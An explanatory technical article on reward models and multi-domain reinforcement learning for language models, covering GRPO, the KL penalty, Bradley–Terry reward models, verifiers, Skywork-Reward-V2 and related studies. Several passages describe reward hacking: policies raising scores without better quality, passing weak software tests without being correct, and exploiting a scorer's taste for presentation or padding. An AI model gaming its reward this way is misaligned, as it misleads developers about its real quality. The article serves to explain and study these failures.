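# General reward models and multi-domain reinforcement learning for language models

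## How language models are trained on scored responses

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model. Developers use reward models to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A general reward model scores responses to many kinds of task, such as mathematics, programming, safety and everyday conversation, including tasks without an answer key.

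Training on scores comes late in a language model's development. In pre-training, developers have the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a huge body of text. They then train it on worked examples of good answers, and finally use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from rewards. Until recently this last stage was small. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, it used about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training, according to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026). For Beam, a model from October 2026, it used more than 1.7 times as many as pre-training. Errors in the scores matter more when so much of the computation goes into raising those scores.

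### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. A domain is a kind of task with its own standard of quality. In each training step, the policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, and the responses differ because text generation involves chance. A scorer, which can be a fixed rule, a suite of software tests or a trained model, then gives each response a number called the reward. Finally, the optimizer slightly changes the policy's weights, and the next step starts with new prompts. DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a first version of the model in *DeepSeek-R1*, for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses to each question.

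The size of each change depends on a quantity called the advantage. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, defines it as how good a response is relative to the average. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that response more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the average with a second network about as large as the policy. Shao and colleagues did away with that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Their algorithm compares each response with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. If the rewards of a group of $G$ responses have the mean $\bar{r}$ and the standard deviation $s$, a response with the reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

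$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

If a model gives four responses to an arithmetic problem and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$, is 0.5. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. A right answer gets a smaller advantage when more of the group is right. In an example from Hugging Face's online course on GRPO, four of eight responses are right, the standard deviation is 0.53, and the advantages are about ±0.94. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

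Now suppose a reward model scores the four responses 7.3, 7.1, 7.1 and 7.1. The advantages are again 1.5 and −0.5, because the formula discards both the level of the scores and their spread. A gap of 0.2 points, which may be noise, changes the policy as much as the gap between a right and a wrong answer. In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which would make the second group's advantages a fifth the size of the first's. Lambert notes that this change also gives less weight to hard questions that only one or two samples got right, which can be the most instructive.

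### The penalty for drift

A policy that trains against an imperfect scorer can find responses that score well and are no better, or are worse. This is reward hacking: raising the score without improving the quality that the score stands for. The usual precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did so in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human comparisons. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the core of its objective is

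$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response from the policy $\pi$, $r$ the reward, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The logarithm compares how likely the two models are to write the response. Its average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for a response that the policy has become ten times as likely to write is about 0.23 points of reward. Ouyang and colleagues also added some ordinary text prediction to the training, because the policy had become worse at standard language benchmarks.

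Later pipelines weakened the penalty. The coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which allowed the policy to move far from its starting point in stages. Lambert reports that many projects that train on automatically checkable answers have removed the penalty.

### Fitting a reward model to preferences

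The reward $r(x,y)$ in RLHF comes from a model trained on human choices. People are poor at scoring responses consistently, so the data usually consist of preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. A scalar reward model outputs a single number with no explanation. Developers build one by taking a language model and replacing the layer that predicts tokens with a layer that outputs this number.

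The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a person choosing response $y_c$ over response $y_r$ depends only on the difference in scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice people in fact made,

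$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points above the other response, and 2.13 if the chosen response is two points below. The larger loss leads to a stronger correction.

For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The reward-model data covered about 33,000 prompts. The labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a model that matched one labeler's choices perfectly would still differ from another's on about 27% of the pairs.

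The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of them leaves it unchanged, as Lambert notes. OpenAI's team set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by the labelers averaged zero. The loss also compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't make a score of 3 on a mathematics problem comparable with a 3 in a conversation. GRPO can still use these scores because it subtracts the average for each prompt.

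Reward models also differ in their inputs and outputs. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes pointwise scoring, which gives each response its own score, from pairwise scoring, which picks the better of two. A Bradley–Terry model learns from pairs but scores pointwise. A generative reward model, or judge, can work either way, and it writes an assessment from which the developer reads a score or a verdict. Pairwise verdicts need an extra step before GRPO can use them, and there can be many of them, since 16 responses to one prompt form 120 pairs. Some developers give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often with weights, for grading a response.

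### Rewards from a check

When a task has a definite right answer, developers don't need a model of human preferences. They can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which keeps the RLHF objective, including the penalty, but replaces the reward model with a verifier. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented training pipeline, introduced the name. Its verifier gives 10 points for a correct response and none for any other. This is a rule verifier, which applies fixed code. A model verifier is a language model that compares the response with a reference answer, a known solution given to the scorer but not to the policy.

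*Tulu 3* used 29,946 prompts from only two domains. Half were school and competition mathematics problems, where the code extracts the final answer and checks for an exact match. The other half were instructions with checkable constraints, and each type of constraint needed its own checking function. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a longer list of domains that suit the method: mathematics, code with unit tests, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games.

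Accuracy can rise sharply in those domains. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards alone, and its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The same model remained weak at writing and at open-ended questions. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) states that the main limitation of current RLVR is that rule-based rewards do not extend to complex tasks. No fixed rule can grade an essay, a piece of advice or the tact of a refusal. RLHF can score any of these because people can compare two examples, but the score is an estimate of a preference. For a long proof, that preference is only as reliable as the labeler's ability to check the proof.

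A policy can also hack a verifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes responses that pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak software tests. Exact checking of mathematics answers also does not protect abilities that the verifier does not test. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, when the team relaxed the penalty and let the policy drift further, its average score over the whole set of evaluations usually fell.

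*Tulu 3* tested adding the reward model's scores to the verifier's rewards on grade-school mathematics. The results were worse than with the verifier alone, apparently because the reward model's scores added noise.

### Why developers want one scorer for many domains

An assistant for the public has to solve equations, write letters and refuse dangerous requests, and its developers need rewards for all of these. The final reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 shows the work involved in building these rewards separately. Rules scored mathematics, code and logic. For general prompts, DeepSeek trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 preference pairs labeled by an earlier DeepSeek model, which judged each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled. The team kept only pairs with a clear preference and balanced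 the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. The safety model learned pointwise from 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe.

The helpfulness model received only the final summary that a user would read, while the safety model also received the reasoning before it. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, so responses to it were rewarded for only that quality.

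Under this arrangement, each further domain would need another dataset and another model. Shao and colleagues also observed that an old reward model may no longer suffice once the policy has changed, and they experimented with retraining it on the policy's new responses together with 10% of the earlier data. Wu describes a trade-off that makes a shared scorer attractive. A trained reward model needs costly preference data but can be reused across tasks, whereas rule-based rewards are cheap and stable but usually tied to one task. OpenAI apparently also sees value in a shared scorer. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the company was relying on a "universal verifier" to rate responses automatically, even in creative writing.

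Such a scorer would have to accept very different inputs, including a number with a reference answer, a program, a long chain of reasoning, and a chat with no correct reply. It would also have to apply the right standard to each. In mathematics, a terse correct solution should score higher than a pleasant wrong one, while in conversation, tone is part of the quality. Standards can also conflict within a single prompt. InstructGPT's labelers prioritized helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A scorer that gives each response a single score has to resolve such conflicts.

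The differences between scores must also be informative. If a judge gives all 16 responses a 7, GRPO has nothing to learn from. Random scores between 6.9 and 7.1 are worse, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and so turns random differences into full-sized updates.

The scorer must also remain accurate while a policy optimizes against it, which is harder than ranking a fixed set of responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured this problem by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, training smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimizing policies against the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell, even as training continued to optimize the proxy score. The KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point, but did not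 measurably improve the gold score at that distance. DeepSeek's developers encountered the problem in production and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, which, ignoring constants, means going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Their theoretical bound also includes a factor for how well comparisons carry over between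 prompts. Preference data spread over unrelated domains would therefore support a smaller gain in each, but the loss may be modest because the factor is inside the logarithm.

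## Skywork-Reward-V2: one preference score for mathematics and conversation

The most direct way to get one scorer for many domains is to train a scalar reward model on preference pairs from all of them. Skywork AI did this on an unusually large scale. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents eight reward models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each model scores responses to every kind of prompt, from equations to requests for travel advice, and the team trained all eight with the Bradley–Terry loss alone. Their main contribution was SynPref-40M, a dataset of 40 million preference pairs, of which 26 million passed the team's checks.

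### Sorting 40 million preference pairs

Liu and colleagues began the project because they were dissatisfied with existing open reward models. Scores on RewardBench, the first benchmark for such models, had risen from about 80 to over 90, but models with higher scores did not reliably do better on newer benchmarks. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or used very similar training data. Liu and colleagues suspected that the problem was the preference data, which was often narrow in scope, labeled by language models, or subject to little quality control.

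Skywork-Reward-V2 uses preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. In over 99% of the pairs, language models wrote the prompt, the responses or both. Requests for information made up 40.4% of the collection, programming 32.7%, advice 10.9%, mathematics 7.5% and creative writing 4.1%.

In the first stage, people and language models labeled about a million pairs over eight rounds. Language models first wrote notes on each pair: the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities the user probably wanted, and a guideline for choosing. Fewer than 20 trained annotators used these notes to verify some of the pairs, producing what the team called gold labels. The annotators had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision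 themselves.

In each round, the team trained a reward model, tested it on the gold pairs, and searched the unverified pool for pairs similar to those the model got wrong or predicted with low confidence. For each gold pair, the search returned eight similar pairs if the probability $p$ that the model assigned to the correct choice was 0.5 or lower, and $\lceil 8(1-p) \rceil$ otherwise, which is two pairs at $p = 0.75$. Several language models then labeled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples.

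The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labor. The team trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs and used it, along with the best model from the first stage, to filter the rest. Where the best model disagreed with a pair's public label, language models judged the pair again. The team kept a public label if it matched the judgment of the new reward model and that of either the best model or the language models. People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones, which swapped the public dataset's better and worse responses.

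Annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70. They labeled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. These labels were a tiny fraction of the final data but had a disproportionately large effect. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial set brought almost no gain. In a single-round test, human labels raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for labels from language models alone.

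Human annotation also helped much less without the tools. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while those who followed the full procedure improved it by 3.2. The team then relabeled gold pairs in several ways to see how often each method matched the original label. People working without language models matched it on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models guided by human examples did best, at 93% and 84%.

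### Benchmark results

The main 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 over seven reward-model benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8, and Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2. An experimental version of the 8-billion-parameter model, which was also trained on the 14 million rejected pairs with their labels reversed, reached 88.6.

Much of the improvement came from being less swayed by style. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, includes a hard category in which the worse response is better presented. The main model chose the better response in 86.5% of these cases, compared with 54.0% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. A policy can learn to use headings and a confident tone much more easily than it can learn to reason correctly, so it can easily exploit a reward model that favors presentation.

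The results on correctness were less even. JudgeBench consists of response pairs for difficult questions with objectively correct answers. On its mathematics questions, the main model scored 89.3%, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 87.5% at its highest effort setting. On programming, the main model scored 78.6% and o3-mini 100%. An ensemble of the language models that helped with the labeling also beat the best Skywork model on the two benchmarks devoted to correctness, but scored lower on the other five.

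Liu and colleagues then used the main reward model for reinforcement learning. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, they reached an average score of 40.9 on four benchmarks of open-ended instruction following, compared with 34.4 when they used the best older Skywork reward model. These benchmarks provide little evidence about whether training on the same preference score can improve a policy's mathematics.

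### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Riverside, tested this with the main Skywork model in *Where and What to Reward?*. Comparisons between RLVR and RLHF usually change both the prompts and the reward, because RLVR combines mathematics prompts with a verifier and RLHF combines conversation prompts with a reward model. If one method gives a better policy, either could be responsible. The team varied the prompts and the reward independently and kept everything else as constant as possible.

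Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter Alibaba model not yet trained to act as an assistant, and used 5,000 prompts from one of three pools or from an even mixture of two. The mathematics pool held competition problems. The web pool held questions on many subjects, mostly science and engineering, from General-Reasoner, a project that extended RLVR beyond mathematics. The chat pool held open-ended requests from the public dataset UltraFeedback, and only 4.4% of them concerned mathematics or statistics.

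A rule-based verifier scored mathematics answers 1 if they matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For web questions, a small model verifier gave 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it found no final answer. The Skywork model could score responses from any pool and never received a reference answer. All runs used PPO without a penalty for drift. Each run had 60 steps, with 1,024 prompts per step and one response per prompt, and took about three hours on eight GPUs.

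The table gives results in percent. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and the AIME column averages scores on the exams of 2024 to 2026. HumanEval tests short Python programs. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge, here the language model Qwen2-72B-Instruct, prefers the policy's answer to one from an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

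| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Rule verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Model verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
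| Web and chat | Model verifier for web, reward model for chat | 77.6 | 11.4 | 81.1 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Mathematics and chat | Rule verifier for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics and chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The policy trained on chat prompts scored 79.2 on MATH500, three problems behind the policy trained on mathematics with a verifier, which scored 79.8. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat-trained policy scored 61.2 and the other scored 29.9. Both the prompts and the reward contributed to this gap. Replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.4 points when training on mathematics prompts and by 12.7 when training on web prompts. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model helps most when a prompt lets responses differ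 in more than the final answer. With the reward model, the score was 34.3 after training on mathematics prompts, 47.8 after web prompts and 61.2 after chat prompts.

The policy trained with the rule verifier scored higher on AIME, the hardest test, with 14.3 against 11.7 for the chat-trained policy. That lead is weak evidence, because two runs of the mathematics-and-chat mixture that differed only in their random seed scored 14.4 and 12.9. When the team repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, which is twice as large, the order reversed, with the chat-trained policy scoring 15.7 on AIME and the verifier-trained policy 13.5. The reward model did worse more consistently on MBPP, another programming test. Among policies trained on mathematics and web prompts, those trained with the reward model scored 56 to 58 and those trained with a verifier scored 61 to 62.

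Yin and colleagues found that training on chat prompts improved the policy's mathematics, and that the gain did not come only from learning to format answers. Just 1.8% of the starting model's responses on MATH500 had correct reasoning in the wrong format, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after chat training. They propose that a strong preference model may encode some aspects of correctness, which would fit the preference model's JudgeBench score in mathematics.

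Another possibility is that brief reinforcement learning of almost any sensible kind brings out abilities that the starting model already has. Several results support this explanation. A run with only 1,000 chat prompts and 15 steps reached 76.4 on MATH500. Mathematics training raised the HumanEval score by 24 points, although the mathematics pool contained almost no programming. With 32 attempts at each of 90 AIME problems, the starting model solved 33.3% of the problems and the chat-trained policy solved 36.7%, a difference of three problems. If this explanation is right, the mathematics gains are weak evidence of how well the reward model judges mathematics. A run with an uninformative reward would help distinguish the two explanations, but the study's main configurations do not include one.

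### Combining the two rewards

Developers who want a model to be good at both mathematics and conversation can mix the training prompts. The simplest mixture was half mathematics and half chat prompts, with the reward model scoring the responses to both. Compared with training on mathematics prompts alone with the same reward model, it barely changed the MATH500 score and raised AlpacaEval 2 from 34.3 to 54.0. Replacing the reward model with the rule verifier for the mathematics half raised MATH500 from 78.6 to 81.0 and AIME from 12.9 to 14.1, but lowered AlpacaEval 2 to 46.5.

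Yin and colleagues also applied the rewards one after the other. Training first on mathematics with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model gave the best mathematics results of the 4-billion-parameter runs, 83.2 on MATH500 and 14.7 on AIME. This policy scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. In the reverse order, AlpacaEval 2 fell from 61.2 after the chat stage to 52.2 after the mathematics stage, and the final MATH500 score was 80.4. When the second stage used web questions instead of mathematics, AlpacaEval 2 fell only to 60.4. Each of these policies trained for 120 steps, twice as many as in the single-stage runs, so some of the improvement in mathematics may come from the longer training.

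### How far the result extends

The policies were small and the training was short. The largest policy had 8 billion parameters, and responses during training were limited to 3,072 tokens. A standard run lasted 60 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It remains untested whether a preference score could replace a verifier over a run as long as DeepSeek's, in which a policy has far more opportunity to exploit errors in the score.

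The pattern was the same in another model family, but mathematics scores changed little. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to 47.2 with training on chat prompts and to 46.8 with training on mathematics using the verifier. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 20.8 to 35.1 with chat prompts and to 23.3 with the verifier.

All the reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Replacing the main reward model with versions of 3 and 4 billion parameters gave MATH500 scores of 78.6 and 80.0 and slightly better Arena-Hard scores, but lowered AlpacaEval 2 to about 54. The smaller models were therefore nearly as useful, but all three were trained on the same preference data, so they may share errors. UltraFeedback, the source of the chat prompts, is one of the public preference datasets that Liu and colleagues evaluated, so the reward models had probably been trained on some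 of the same prompts. That would make chat an easy domain for them.

Language models graded all the open-ended answers. As a check, Yin and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash regrade three of the policies. Its scores were much lower. The chat-trained policy scored 21.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and 40.5 on Arena-Hard, while the policy trained on mathematics with the verifier scored 8.9 and 32.8. The order of the policies did not change, so the chat-trained policy's advantage does not depend on a single judge. Longer answers do not explain it either, since the chat-trained policy still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. Both judges and the reward model could still favor answers that people would not. The best evidence against this comes from Skywork's own test on held-out human judgments, in which the reward model agreed with people 81.2% of the time,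 compared with 74.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Why scores from different prompts are not comparable

The mixed runs also had to put two kinds of reward on a common scale. Even a single reward model does not provide such a scale across domains, because the Bradley–Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that each prompt's scores can therefore have a different arbitrary offset.

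Suppose a reward model scores a correct solution to an equation 14 and a wrong one 12, and scores good travel advice 3 and poor advice 1. The better response leads by two points in both cases. Subtracting 13 from both mathematics scores changes them to 1 and −1, and the model still fits the preference data equally well. The wrong solution's original nine-point lead over the good advice is therefore meaningless.

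A training algorithm that ignored this would do damage. If it compared all four responses with their common average of 7.5, the advantages would be

| Response | Score | Advantage over the common average | Advantage over the prompt's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 14 | +6.5 | +1 |
| Wrong solution | 12 | +4.5 | −1 |
| Good travel advice | 3 | −4.5 | +1 |
| Poor travel advice | 1 | −6.5 | −1 |

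With the common average, the policy would learn to write wrong solutions and to avoid good advice. GRPO avoids this by subtracting each prompt's own average. PPO, which the Riverside team used, removes the offset to the extent that its second network predicts each prompt's average score. Developers face the same problem outside reinforcement learning if they use one cutoff to select good responses from several domains. A cutoff of 10 would keep both solutions and discard both pieces of advice.

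Subtracting the average leaves the scale of the rewards unchanged. In the runs that combined a verifier with the reward model, Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's range. A two-point lead in conversation then counts as 0.1, while the gap between a right and a wrong mathematics answer counts as 1. Without the division, the lead in conversation would count twice as much as the correct answer. The divisor therefore affects how much weight conversation gets relative to mathematics. It also makes the two mathematics-and-chat mixtures harder to compare, because they differed in the scale of their chat rewards as well as in their mathematics reward. Some of the drop from 54.0 to 46.5 on AlpacaEval 2 in the run with the verifier may come from the smaller chat rewards.

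GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the exchange rate unnecessary, because every prompt's advantages then have the same spread. The price is more noise, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, show. They write each reward as $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the true quality of the response and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the rewards for one prompt is then about $\text{Var}(f) + \tau^2$, and noise makes up the fraction

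$$\frac{\tau^2}{\text{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$$

of it.

A reward model's noise might have a standard deviation of 0.5. On a mathematics problem that the policy sometimes solves, the standard deviation of true quality might be 2, so noise would make up 0.25/4.25, or 6%, of the reward variance. On a simple question that the policy always answers well, the standard deviation of true quality might be only 0.1, so noise would make up 0.25/0.26, or 96%. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation gives both prompts equal influence on the policy, although the reward differences on the second are almost entirely noise. Without the division, the rewards for the second prompt have about a quarter of the spread of the first, so the noise has correspondingly less effect.

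Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 10,000 conversation prompts and a Bradley–Terry reward model from another developer. Leaving out the division raised AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7 to 52.6 and the creative-writing score on Arena-Hard from 61.1 to 68.1. It made little difference in mathematics with exact 0-or-1 rewards, because those rewards contain no noise. When training covers several domains, keeping the division gives too much weight to prompts on which the scorer barely separates the responses, but removing it gives more weight to domains whose scores spread widely.

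Wang and colleagues offer a different solution. For each prompt they choose a reference response that counts as good enough, and replace the raw reward with

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference. The offset cancels, and a score has the same meaning for every prompt, provided the references are equally demanding. The transformation also reduces the reward for improving responses that are already good. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, the raw rewards can make the second ten times as likely relative to the first, while the transformed rewards make it only 1% more likely. The method needs a suitable reference for each prompt. For harmlessness, the team used canned refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and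 set the reference at the 85th percentile of their scores.

### Several qualities in one number

The same team considered an example with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. One response beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so adding them gives no advantage to the balanced response over the lopsided one. A single preference model can hide the same trade-off, because its training labels show which response won but not on which quality. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one reward model may not capture the full variety of human preferences. In their early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format.

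*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general objection to scalar reward models. Quality includes helpfulness, accuracy, safety and style, and a single number discards information about the trade-offs among them. A policy trained on that number will improve whichever quality affects it most, possibly at the expense of the rest. The paper's remedy builds on the General Preference Model, introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

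The General Preference Model represents each response as a point in $k$ separate planes, with two coordinates in each plane. To compare responses $i$ and $j$, it computes a score in every plane $l$,

$$s_l(i,j) = v_i^{(2l)} v_j^{(2l-1)} - v_i^{(2l-1)} v_j^{(2l)},$$

and adds the scores with weights $\lambda_l(x)$ that can depend on the prompt. The logistic function turns the sum into the probability that $i$ beats $j$. Exchanging the two responses reverses the sign of every score, so the probabilities of the two outcomes always add up to 1.

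This form can represent circular preferences. If responses are points in a single plane at distance 1 from the center, the score is the sine of the angle between two responses. If A, B and C lie 120 degrees apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 0.87 and a probability of 70%. Giving each response a single number cannot reproduce this, since A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A. Circular preferences can arise when people judge different pairs by different qualities. Liu's team instead tried to remove contradictory labels from the data before fitting a single score.

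To train a policy, Umer and colleagues sample eight responses to a prompt and score each one against the others in every plane. They subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation separately in each plane before adding the results. Suppose a padded response is 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average in one plane and one standard deviation below it in each of two others. Its total is −0.5, and the policy learns to avoid it. If the standard deviations in the three planes were 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05, adding the scores without dividing by them would give 0.75 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.65, and the policy would learn to pad its answers. A monitor also tracks each plane's share of the total variance. If the shares move too far from their initial values, the monitor reduces the weight of the plane that has grown and strengthens the penalty for drift.

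The team trained a General Preference Model with three planes and a Bradley–Terry model on the same earlier Skywork dataset, then used each to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After three passes over the prompts, the new method scored 56.5 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.9 for GRPO with the Bradley–Terry model. Its answers were also shorter, with an average length of 1,600 compared with 1,893. With a single plane, the new method scored only 44.2, so most of the gain came from the additional planes. Without the monitor, its score was 52.8 after three passes and fell to 47.8 after five, while the run with the monitor stayed at 56.5.

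The size of the advantage depends on the benchmark and on when in training the runs are compared. On WildBench, which uses real user requests, the scores were 38.0 and 35.4. On a newer version of Arena-Hard they were 1.3% and 0.8%, a difference of two or three prompts out of 500. The Bradley–Terry run had peaked before the third pass, so stopping it earlier would have narrowed the gap. GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval answers, with no human judges. Using six planes instead of three lowered the AlpacaEval score slightly, to 55.7. The team suspects that dividing each plane by its own standard deviation amplified noise in the extra planes.

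The policy still receives one number for each response, and that number depends on the weights of the planes. The General Preference Model can adapt these weights to the prompt. A scorer for several domains would need this ability to give more weight to accuracy in mathematics and to tone in conversation. Umer and colleagues switched this feature off in their main experiments and gave all planes equal initial weights. The policy improved in mathematics and programming, but they caution against treating this as a substitute for training with verifiers.

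## Model verifiers that check answers against a reference in many subjects

A verifier checks only correctness, so it avoids the trade-offs inside a preference score. Outside mathematics and programming, however, correctness is harder to check automatically. The simplest solution is to choose a separate verifier for each domain and train one policy on prompts from all of them. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for this purpose, GURU, with about 92,000 examples from six domains.

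| Domain | Tasks | Verifier | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition problems | Rule, with symbolic comparison | 54,400 |
| Code | Programming problems | Test suite | 18,100 |
| Logic | Grid, ordering and graph puzzles | Rule | 6,300 |
| Tabular | Questions about data in tables | Rule | 6,100 |
| Simulation | Predicting a program's output or input without running it | Rule | 3,700 |
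| Science | Questions from the web | Model with 1.5 billion parameters | 3,600 |

Every verifier gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. Science answers vary too much in form for fixed rules to check, so Cheng and colleagues used the model verifier from General-Reasoner. They considered both the science questions and this verifier noisy, and kept only questions on which a strong model's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points higher than a weak model's. Difficulty filtering cut the science set from 31,700 questions to 3,600.

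### Which domains gain from training on others

To measure transfer between domains, Cheng and colleagues took 3,000 examples from each domain and trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, either on one domain or on all 18,000 examples. Mathematics, code and science improved even when the training examples came from other domains, while logic, simulation and tabular tasks improved little without examples of their own. They suggest that the base models had been pre-trained on much more data from the first three domains, so reinforcement learning of almost any kind could bring out those abilities. The gains in mathematics that Yin and colleagues got from chat prompts fit this explanation.

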